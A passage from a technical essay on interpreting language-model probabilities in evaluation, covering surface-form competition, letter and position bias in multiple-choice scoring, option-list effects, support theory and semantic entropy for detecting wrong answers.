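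$$C(x) = \sum_{y \in L}\bigl(P(G_y \mid x) - p(y \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the list of options. In the bathing example, the class of "Whirlpool bath" has 0.66 and the option itself 0.01. If the other options have no unlisted wordings with any probability, $C$ is 0.65.

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so $C$ is usually impossible to compute exactly. It can't be larger than the total probability off the list, though, and that is easy to compute:

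$$0 \le C(x) \le R, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{y \in L} p(y \mid x).$$

For the bathing question, $R$ is 0.95. (Wiegreffe and colleagues leave the end token out of their string probabilities, so they have to assume that no option is the beginning of another. This failed for at most 24 of the 1,140 questions they took from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.)

The same quantity can be used to test whether competition could have changed the model's answer. Let $a$ be the most probable option, with probability $p_1$, and let $p_2$ be the probability of the runner-up. If $R < p_1 - p_2$, then $a$ would remain the most probable option if all the wordings of every option were counted.

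To prove it, take any other option $b$. Assuming that no two listed options mean the same, every wording of $b$ except $b$ itself is off the list. Together these wordings have a probability of at most $R$, so

$$P(G_b \mid x) \le p(b \mid x) + R \le p_2 + R < p_1 \le P(G_a \mid x).$$

The strict inequality in the middle is the condition $R < p_1 - p_2$, rearranged.

Suppose a question has two listed options, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. The options differ by only 0.20, and the remaining 0.60 belongs to unlisted strings. If 0.25 of that goes to other wordings of the second option and none to other wordings of the first, the second option's meaning has a total probability of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the first. If the listed probabilities are instead 0.70 and 0.25, only 0.05 belongs to unlisted strings. Even if all of it went to other wordings of the second option, that option's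 total would be 0.30, still below 0.70.

A question that fails the test may still be unaffected by competition, because the probability outside the list can go to strings such as "I don't know", which aren't wordings of any option. The test can therefore rule out competition as the cause of an error, but it can't show that competition was the cause.

### Less competition, but not always fewer errors

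Showing the model the options can reduce $R$. In one OpenBookQA item, the model completes "kinetics change stored energy into motion and", and the options are "snacks", "naps", "kites" and "warmth". "Heat" is as good an ending as "warmth" when the model doesn't see the options, but including them in the prompt should shift probability from "heat" to "warmth".

Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on six models in early 2023. Meta's OPT 30B and two versions of GPT-3, curie and davinci, were base models. OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 and Google's FLAN-T5 XXL had further training, mostly on following instructions. The table shows the results on MMLU with one worked example in the prompt and the options added as plain text. "Cleared" is the share of questions on which the test rules out competition.

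| Model | Probability on the options | Cleared | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 30B | 3% → 71% | 1% → 38% | 33.9% → 30.8% |
| GPT-3 curie | 3% → 58% | 1% → 25% | 34.2% → 31.2% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4% → 80% | 3% → 52% | 38.5% → 38.1% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3% → 85% | 1% → 66% | 38.1% → 38.6% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3% → 93% | 1% → 89% | 34.2% → 52.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% → 95% | 4% → 95% | 47.5% → 64.4% |

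When models weren't shown the answer options, competition between wordings could have affected almost any answer. Showing the options removed much of that possibility for every model, but accuracy rose substantially for only two. On CommonsenseQA, the base models' accuracy fell sharply, from 57.4% to 35.4% for OPT and from 63.5% to 51.3% for davinci. On MMLU, the base models made about as many errors with the options as without them, so competition alone can't explain most of those errors.

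The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition, however, because adding the options changes more than the probabilities of their wordings. A formatted list looks less like ordinary text, which may make the task harder for a base model and hide some of the gain from reduced competition. For the two models that improved, the gain may have come more from comparing the options than from knowing which words to use.

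Another comparison supports this separation between wording and choice. With no worked examples, showing the models only the options of MMLU questions raised the average probability on the options from 0% to 67%, while accuracy stayed not far above guessing, at 30%. Adding the question hardly changed the total probability on the options but improved accuracy. From the list, the model mainly learns which strings to use, and the question helps it choose among them.

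Domain conditional PMI still helped when the prompt omitted the answer options. On MMLU with eight worked examples, it raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 52.1% to 57.2% without the options, but lowered it from 67.4% to 53.2% when the prompt listed them with letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise using the correction and omitting the options for base models, and listing the options without the correction for instruction-tuned models.

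### Evidence from newer models

The models in these experiments are far weaker than current ones, and later results only partly support the advice. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025) reports that showing the answer options raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 57% to 70% on a Finnish version of ARC Challenge. The Finnish-oriented Poro models often scored lower in that format, although they were also instruction-tuned.

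The PMI correction did worse on larger models in one study. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared ways of scoring models during training. One criterion was how far the best model's score stood above chance, relative to the noise in the scores. On this criterion, PMI beat other scoring rules in 66% of comparisons on models with 2 billion parameters, but in 17% on models with 7 to 9 billion. They regard the difference as only suggestive because they tested just three of the larger models.

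A more direct test is to score several wordings of every option. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, used another language model to write alternatives, so that each option had up to six wordings, and scored each option by its most probable wording. On a question about identifying minerals, their 1-billion-parameter model gave "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" a log-probability of −28.9. It gave "Streak test", the name of that procedure, −10.6, or about 90 million times the probability. Using the more probable wording changed the model's answer from wrong to right.

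Wording also affected the comparison between models trained on the same content. Janeiro and colleagues trained one English model on a set of documents and another on the same documents after translation into Spanish and back. On ARC Easy, the models got 72.3% and 70.0% with standard scoring. Using the best wording of each option gave 70.4% and 70.3%.

So the gap closed mainly because the better model lost points. For an English model of the same size, the extra wordings turned 102 wrong answers on ARC Easy into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. In one case, the model had scored the correct answer, "They slow down", above "They speed up". After rewording, it scored "Their speed increases" slightly above "Their speed decreases". The original wording had obscured how weakly the model distinguished between the two answers.

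Rewording only the right option raised accuracy by about 8 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and by about 14 points for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. Four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gained 5 to 9 points. These gains overstate the effect of rewording, because wrong options have better wordings too. Rewording only the wrong options lowered the smaller models' accuracy by about as much as rewording the right one raised it.

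Janeiro and colleagues also added up the probabilities of each option's wordings, which comes closest to comparing meaning classes. Here are the results for their English models:

| Model size and test | Original wording | Sum over wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion, ARC Easy | 72.3% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion, ARC Challenge | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| 8 billion, ARC Challenge | 54.4% | 57.3% |
| 1 billion, HellaSwag | 44.4% | 41.3% |
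| 8 billion, HellaSwag | 54.6% | 51.5% |

Competition evidently changes individual answers in these models, but it doesn't consistently make the models look worse than they are, contrary to what Holtzman and colleagues had supposed. The sums are partial, since six wordings can't cover every way a model might phrase an answer. They may also slightly favour the right option, because its wordings could include the paraphrasing model's own free answer to the question, which Janeiro and colleagues kept only when it was correct.

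## Choosing from a list of answer options

When a model is given a lettered list of options and replies with a letter, different wordings of the same answer don't compete for probability. But the probability of a letter is not the probability of the answer's wording, and it depends on the letters, their order and the other options on the list.

### One question in three formats

Take the question about Australia's capital again, with the options A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Melbourne and D. Perth. There are three common ways to find out which option a model chooses (the numbers are invented):

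| Format | What the model sees | Number for Canberra | What it is the probability of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring the text | the question | 0.36 | the reply is exactly "Canberra." |
| Scoring the letter | the question and the options | 0.80 | the first token of the reply is "B" |
| Matching the written answer | the question and the options | 0.83 | the reply is one that a reader would match to option B |

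To estimate the last number, one samples, say, a hundred replies and counts the share that pick Canberra, whether they read "B", "Canberra" or "The answer is B, because...". This number is a class probability, and any mistakes in matching replies to options affect the estimate. Many evaluations generate only one reply, taking the most probable token at each step, which gives an answer but no probability.

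The letter format is popular because it takes little compute and often works well. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest base model at the time, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of tests with lettered options. They considered it crucial that the model was given the options before choosing. Otherwise, probability would be split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and they would not expect the probabilities to be calibrated.

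### Letters and positions

A model may give "A" more probability than "D" whatever the two letters stand for, which is called token bias. It may also favour whichever option comes first or last, which is called position bias. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models for both biases. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer for every MMLU question to the same letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

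| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama 30B's accuracy varied by 27 points depending on the letter, and Falcon's preference ran in the opposite direction.

To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 5.5 points. They then shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, which breaks the link between letter and position. If position were the cause, this should have evened out accuracy across the letters, but the standard deviation fell only to 5.1. When they removed the letters and asked for the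 text of the option, it fell to 1.0.

They concluded that token bias was the main cause. Not every model fits this explanation. Llama 30B kept a pronounced bias when the letters were removed, and for two Llama 2 models the imbalance rose slightly on two of the tests. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order didn't help, and having it reason first helped only a little.

### Dividing out the letter's prior

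Zheng and colleagues propose a correction called PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two factors, a prior for the letter and a preference for the option behind it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, I) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\; P_{\text{debiased}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q).$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th letter, $q$ the question, $I$ an ordering of the options and $o_{I(i)}$ the option that this ordering puts behind the letter. The method has five steps:

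1. Pick a small share of the test questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each of these in every rotation of the options, so that each option stands behind each letter once.
3. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Exponentiate the averages and rescale them to sum to 1. This gives the letter prior for that question.
4. Average these priors over the chosen questions.
5. Ask every remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its average prior, and rescale.

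Step 3 works because each option appears under each letter equally often. The options therefore add the same amount to each letter's average, and any difference between the averages comes from the prior.

Suppose there are only two options, the letter priors are 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, and the model's preference is 0.70 for Canberra and 0.30 for Sydney. Someone who can see only the letter probabilities would get these (again invented) numbers:

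| Order | "A" | "B" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Sydney, B. Canberra | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| A. Canberra, B. Sydney | 0.903 | 0.097 |

In the first order, the model picks Sydney. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives 0.755 for A and 0.189 for B, which rescale to 0.80 and 0.20, the true priors. Dividing the first row by these priors gives 0.79 for Sydney and 1.84 for Canberra, which rescale to 0.30 and 0.70.

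A simpler correction is to average each option's probability over all the orders. For Canberra this gives (0.368 + 0.903)/2 = 0.64, which picks the right city but understates the preference. Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging flattened the models' predictions. Averaging also takes more runs of the model. With four options, it needs four runs per question, while PriDe with 5% of the questions needs an average of 1.15.

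The paper goes too far in calling the debiased number the model's "true belief" about an option. The number recovers a fixed preference only if the model has one, meaning that the order of the options changes only which letter's prior applies to which option. Later results suggest that the order usually has other effects too. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) describes a method that divides out a label prior and averages over rotations of the options. On tasks with 20 options, it reduced the share of answers that changed with the order from 0.33 to 0.18 or less, but not to zero.

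### Newer models

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the American law-school admission test, found that shuffling the options of 1,037 questions barely changed accuracy. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%, Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 98.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98.6% to 98.5%. Scores this high leave little room for position bias to show. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

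The same paper explains how to separate a model's bias from its accuracy. If every option appears equally often in every position, the spread in how often the model picks each letter equals the flip rate times the skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes with the order of the options, and the skew is the spread of letter choices on those questions alone. A flip rate of 0.10 and a skew of 0.20 give an overall spread of only 0.02.

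Across the conditions in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the flip rate had a strong negative correlation with accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew was only weakly correlated with it (−0.33). So more accurate models look less biased mainly because the order of the options can change their answers on fewer questions. On those questions, they may still strongly favor one letter.

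Removing the question is one way to make a strong model unsure. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the options of legal exam questions and moved the right answer through all four positions. If a model ignored the content of the options, its accuracies for the four positions would sum to 1, because each would equal the rate at which it picks that position. They summed to 1.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.01 for GPT-5.6, so both models got some information from the options alone. Sonnet 4.6 had a strong preference among the positions, while GPT-5.6 picked them almost equally often. The bias on these items depended more on an option's position than on its letter, the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found for most of their models.

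Questions without a right answer can also reveal a bias. In the arms-control scenarios of *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), GPT chose the second of two options in 61.8% of about 6,700 answers, Claude in 54.7% and Gemini in 49.9%. In another two-option set from the same benchmark, on nuclear proliferation, all three rates were within a quarter of a percentage point of 50%. A letter prior estimated on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

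### The first token and the written answer

A letter's probability as the first token represents the model's choice only if the model starts its reply with the letter it chooses. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked this on six assistant models. They took the most probable letter as the first token, let the model write its full reply, and used a trained classifier to decide which option the reply chose. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the two often disagreed:

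| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

A model's first token and written answer can have similar accuracies even if they often disagree. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two accuracies differ by less than a point, although the answers disagreed on 15% of the questions.

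Some of the disagreement between first-token choices and written answers came from replies that open with "Sure" or refuse to answer. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" section, but the first-token method still recorded a choice for each. The prompt also affected first-token choices. On opinion-poll questions, an example ending in "Answer: C" made C the most probable first letter for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. For five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the options were reordered.

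Even when a reply starts with an option letter, that letter may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is just an article. Its remedy is prefilling, which means writing the first words of the reply for the model so that an option letter has to come next.

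Newer models follow answer formats better, though not always. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B yes/no questions and added the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The median total was 0.968, but when the question was whether either of two labels applied, the total was below 0.8 in 30% of cases. Rescaling "yes" and "no" to sum to 1 hides this shortfall.

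Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the letter's probability even less informative. After writing "so the capital must be Canberra", a model gives B, the letter for Canberra, a probability close to 1, no matter how often its reasoning would have led to Sydney instead. One has to sample whole replies and count how often the model answers B.

### What the other options do

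Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.40 and one listed rival 0.10, with the rest going to answers off the list. Rescaling over the list gives the answer 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If the list also includes a second rival at 0.30, the answer gets 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. In general, for a list $L$,

$$P(a \mid L) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in L} p(b)}.$$

If the original 0.40 is a credence, then 0.80 and 0.50 are both correct conditional credences that the answer is right, the first given that one of two options is right and the second given that one of three is. Multiplying each by the credence that the right answer is on its list gives the unconditional credence again, since 0.80 × 0.50 and 0.50 × 0.80 are both 0.40. That second factor can't be determined from the rescaled number alone.

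A model given a list of answers has to pick one, even if it would otherwise have written something else. This affects accuracy in practice. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports higher accuracy on questions about the news with answer options than without them, by an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini.

Even the conditional reading requires that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. In the example they stay at 4 to 1. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, holds automatically if one scores each option without showing the model the list. Once the options are in the prompt, the probability of each can depend on all the others.

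Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this mainly on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The task was to sort messages, such as questions to a bank, by what the customer wanted. They began with the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option. The table shows the typical factor by which the third option changed the odds between the first two, on questions where both were serious candidates.

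| System | How it scores the options | Change in the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kev-4B | each separately, then rescaled | 1.01 to 1.03 |
| Jev | the whole list in one question | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | text of each option, with the list in the prompt | 2.0 to 3.0 |

Jev's odds moved by a factor of about 1.2 even when the added option was an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, the factor was about 2.8, and on average the shift lowered the odds of the right label. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that longer lists increased the odds of the right option against any fixed rival in Laya, a small open model of the same kind. So there is no general rule for converting a probability from one list into a probability for another.

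A shift in the odds is sometimes reasonable. People who write tests choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so a good test-taker can learn something from the list. But an unrelated news topic among banking requests is almost no evidence about which request is the right one, so conditional credences shouldn't change because of it.

### None of the above

Adding "none of the above" should remove the condition, since the list then covers every possibility. In the last example, the answer would keep its probability of 0.40, its first rival would keep 0.10, and "none of the above" would get the remaining 0.50.

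Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for the new option were much worse calibrated than those for the option it replaced. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it 20 worked examples didn't help.

Later experiments replaced the right answer. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced it with "none of the others", so that this option was correct every time. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5% across models, and some models did worse than guessing. The paper takes this as evidence that the models had been recognizing memorized answers. Part of the drop could also come from the task getting harder, because the model now has to reject every other option instead of spotting the right one. The wide range suggests that the problem depends heavily on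 the model, and the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

The wording of an option also affects how often a model chooses it. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems with five options, the last of which was always correct. The model chose the last option 16.7% of the time when it was worded "Something else" and 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above", although the two phrases mean the same thing at the end of a list.

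### Support theory

People's probability judgments also depend on wording. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability that $A$ holds rather than $B$ is

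$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

If a description covers several possibilities, its support is at most the sum of their supports when they are listed separately. "Some other city" brings fewer cities to mind than a list does. Suppose "Canberra" has a support of 6 and "some other city" a support of 2. Canberra's judged probability is then 6/8 = 0.75. Dividing "some other city" into "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "a city other than these", with supports of 2, 1 and 1, lowers Canberra's judged probability to 6/10 = 0.60 without any new information about Australia.

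Li and colleagues take three predictions from the theory. Judgments of a claim and its negation should sum to about 1, because both judgments depend on the same two supports. Judgments of three or more exhaustive possibilities should sum to more than 1, because people compare each possibility with all the others lumped together. Spelling out the parts of an event should also raise its judged probability.

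They tested the last two on sets of three labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's separate yes/no probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, above 1 as the theory predicts for people, but those of Qwen3.8-27B, read from the first token, summed to 0.71. Spelling out the parts didn't raise the probability in either model. Both gave "the label is either X or Y" less probability than "the label is not Z", by 0.05 for Jev and 0.06 for Qwen. So these models' probabilities depend on how the options are described, but support theory doesn't predict how.

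Dividing up the alternatives does have an effect when a system scores options separately and rescales, because each added wording increases the total. Suppose an answer scores 0.40 and its only rival scores 0.10. The answer's rescaled probability is 0.80, but it drops to 0.67 if the rival is listed in two wordings that score 0.10 each. Rajput and colleagues tested this dilution by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. Kev-4B showed most of the expected dilution. Jev showed little, with the right label's probability dropping only from 0.656 to 0.640, where full dilution would have given 0.49. But Jev didn't treat the two wordings as equivalent, since the paraphrase got only about a third of their joint probability.

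*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses two other explanations of why people's judgments are incoherent. In both, a person has a coherent probability for each event but reports it with error, because the judgment rests on either a few mental samples or noisy ones. The average of many such judgments can still be incoherent. Li and colleagues note that such accounts explain why people's judgments obey some rules of probability on average and break others. Random error can't fully explain how models respond to option lists, though, because the Qwen3.5-4B-Base readout gives the same numbers every time, and adding one option still changed its odds by a factor of two to three.

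## Adding up the probability of answers that mean the same

Letting a model answer in its own words avoids the effects of an option list, but it again requires adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, uses a made-up medical case to illustrate the benefit of adding them up. After one prompt, a model writes "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. After a reworded prompt with the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but both phrases call for the same action, and their probabilities still add up to 0.60.

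Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned the idea into a procedure for free-form answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised it and tested it more widely in the journal *Nature*. The procedure returns the semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over meaning classes:

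$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x).$$

The class probability $P(c \mid x)$ is the sum of $P(s \mid x)$ over all strings $s$ in the class $c$. The class probabilities could serve as credences, but their entropy couldn't, because it stays the same if the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" swap probabilities.

### From ten answers to one number

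Nobody can list every string a model might write, so the procedure works from a sample:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten, and keep all the answers.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
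3. Give each group a weight, based on the number of answers in it or on their string probabilities, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the weights.

(A "group" is a set of sampled answers that the procedure has put together. With a perfect judge of meaning, it would be the part of a meaning class that turned up in the sample.)

Two sentences entail each other if neither can be true without the other. The comparison has to include the question, since "Canberra." makes no claim by itself. Kuhn and colleagues checked entailment with a separate model, a version of the small language model DeBERTa trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For one-sentence answers, Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to choose among the same three labels. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each of which must be checked in both directions, but comparing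 each answer only with the first member of each existing group usually takes far fewer checks.

Suppose ten draws on the question about Australia's capital come out as follows. (The probabilities are again invented, and the list adds three wordings to those in the original example.)

| String | Times drawn | String probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Canberra." | 4 | 0.36 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 2 | 0.24 |
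| "It's Canberra." | 1 | 0.06 |
| "Canberra is the capital." | 1 | 0.05 |
| "Australia's capital is Canberra." | 1 | 0.04 |
| "Sydney." | 1 | 0.08 |

If every string counts as a separate outcome, the shares are 0.4, 0.2 and four of 0.1, which gives an entropy of 2.32 bits. The maximum for ten answers is 3.32 bits, so the model looks quite unsure. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves nine for Canberra and one for Sydney, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits because most of the variation was in the wording.

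### Counts, string probabilities and per-token averages

There are several ways to do step 3, and they don't all estimate class probabilities. Here are four of them, applied to the same ten draws:

| What a group's weight adds up | Canberra | Sydney | Rescaled | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for each draw | 9 | 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
| string probability, once per distinct string | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.46 bits |
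| string probability, once per draw | 2.07 | 0.08 | 0.96, 0.04 | 0.23 bits |
| per-token average, once per draw | 6.33 | 0.43 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.34 bits |

Counting how many sampled answers fall into each class requires only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues call the entropy calculated from these counts discrete semantic entropy, and used it for GPT-4, whose probabilities weren't available at the time. If the answers are grouped correctly, the share that falls into a class equals, on average, the probability of that class under the sampling settings.

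Adding the probabilities of distinct strings gives more information. Canberra has a class probability of at least 0.75 and Sydney of at least 0.08. The remaining 0.17 belongs to strings that didn't turn up, so Canberra's class probability is between 0.75 and 0.92. Rescaling the two sums to 0.90 and 0.10 discards this information. In *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) argue from their experiments that the probability of unobserved strings matters a great deal, and that methods that estimate uncertainty from samples should include it. Dixon likewise keeps a separate category for language that matches none of the declared meanings. The bounds become useless for long answers, though, because ten long strings may have a total probability close to zero.

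The third way resembles the second but introduces an error. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) gives a formula for semantic entropy that adds up string probabilities over draws, so a string drawn four times is counted four times. A string with probability $p$ is drawn in proportion to $p$ and then weighted by $p$, so its expected weight is proportional to $p^2$. Suppose one answer has a single wording at 0.50 and another has five wordings at 0.10 each. Their class probabilities are equal, but their expected weights are proportional to 0.25 and 0.05, so the first answer gets about 83% of the total expected weight. An answer thus loses weight when its probability is split among several wordings, which is the surface form competition the method was designed to remove.

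Farquhar and colleagues' main version uses length-normalized scores, meaning the average log-probability per token. They normalize because long strings would otherwise contribute more to the entropy and because the adjustment has had some success in practice, though they concede that it has little theoretical justification. The exponentials of these averages can add up to more than 1, so the paper rescales them, but this doesn't turn them into class probabilities.

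In the example, most of the per-token averages lie between 0.4 and 0.9, so every draw gets roughly the same weight and the result stays fairly close to plain counting. This may partly explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that discrete semantic entropy performed about as well as the main version.

Another problem with Kuhn and colleagues' original estimator is that it averages $-\log P(c \mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight, which the paper calls unbiased. With two groups at 0.90 and 0.10, it gives (0.15 + 3.32)/2 = 1.74 bits instead of the correct 0.47. Averaging over the ten draws, nine of which are in the first group, would give the right answer. The *Nature* version fixes the problem by weighting each group by its rescaled score. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also criticizes the original paper for introducing semantic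 entropy without proper theoretical grounding, and derives it from uncertainty measures for classifiers.

Kuhn and colleagues didn't evaluate class probabilities as probabilities because, they argued, this would require the total probability of every way of saying the correct answer, which they considered intractable for free-form text. I think this is too pessimistic about sampling, because the share of draws with the correct meaning estimates that total without anyone listing the wordings. The obstacle is that the estimate is noisy when there are few draws. If nine of ten draws give Canberra, a standard 95% confidence interval for the class probability runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1. Getting within about three percentage points would take around 400 draws.

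### Does it find wrong answers?

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy can detect wrong answers, especially those they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

The experiment used 400 questions from each of five collections: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. Six assistant models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question in one sentence. Some of the questions come with passages, but the models weren't given these because they made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question, each model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong against a reference answer,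 and ten answers at a temperature of 1, which were used to calculate the entropy.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For semantic entropy, higher confidence means lower entropy. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. These are the averages over the 30 combinations of model and question collection:

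| Score | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, length-normalized | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether a stated answer is true. In this experiment, the model also saw its ten sampled answers and some worked examples.

The advantage of 0.1 over string entropy is strong evidence that grouping by meaning removes irrelevant variation. It isn't evidence that the class probabilities are right as numbers, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers. Halving every entropy would leave it unchanged. (Whether class probabilities match the frequency of right answers requires a separate test of calibration.)

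Kuhn and colleagues' earlier results suggest that much of the signal comes from the number of groups the answers fall into. They drew ten answers per question from the base model OPT 30B. On TriviaQA, the answers fell into 1.89 groups on average when the model got the question right and 3.89 when it got it wrong. The number of groups alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. There the number of groups had an AUROC of 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.77.

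The sampling settings that detect errors best may not be the right ones for measuring credence. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced the variety of the answers against their accuracy. Keeling and Street argue that confidence should be read at the training temperature, which would rule out that setting.

AUROC figures in general can also mislead if correctness is judged poorly. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used an automated judge of correctness, only 14 checked it against human judgments. When Ilia and Aziz replaced human judgments with poor automated ones, the best of seven uncertainty scores often dropped to between fourth and sixth place. Good automated judges distorted the ranking much less. Farquhar and colleagues compared GPT-4's marking with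 human marking, so this concern applies less to the *Nature* results.

Ilia and Aziz's comparison is less favourable to semantic entropy. They tested seven scores on four small models and three sets of questions, and had people mark the answers. Semantic entropy didn't come first in any of the twelve combinations of model and question set. The scores that did included P(True), confidence stated in words and plain string probability. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the exact order of the scores is uncertain, but semantic entropy's large lead in *Nature* evidently doesn't hold in every setting.

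### Meanings that the sample misses

A meaning class with a probability of 0.05 is absent from ten independent draws with probability $0.95^{10}$, which is about 0.60. The table gives the same calculation for other values:

| Class probability | Missed by 10 draws | Missed by 20 draws | Missed by 100 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 11% | 1% | almost never |
| 0.10 | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
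| 0.05 | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 82% | 37% |

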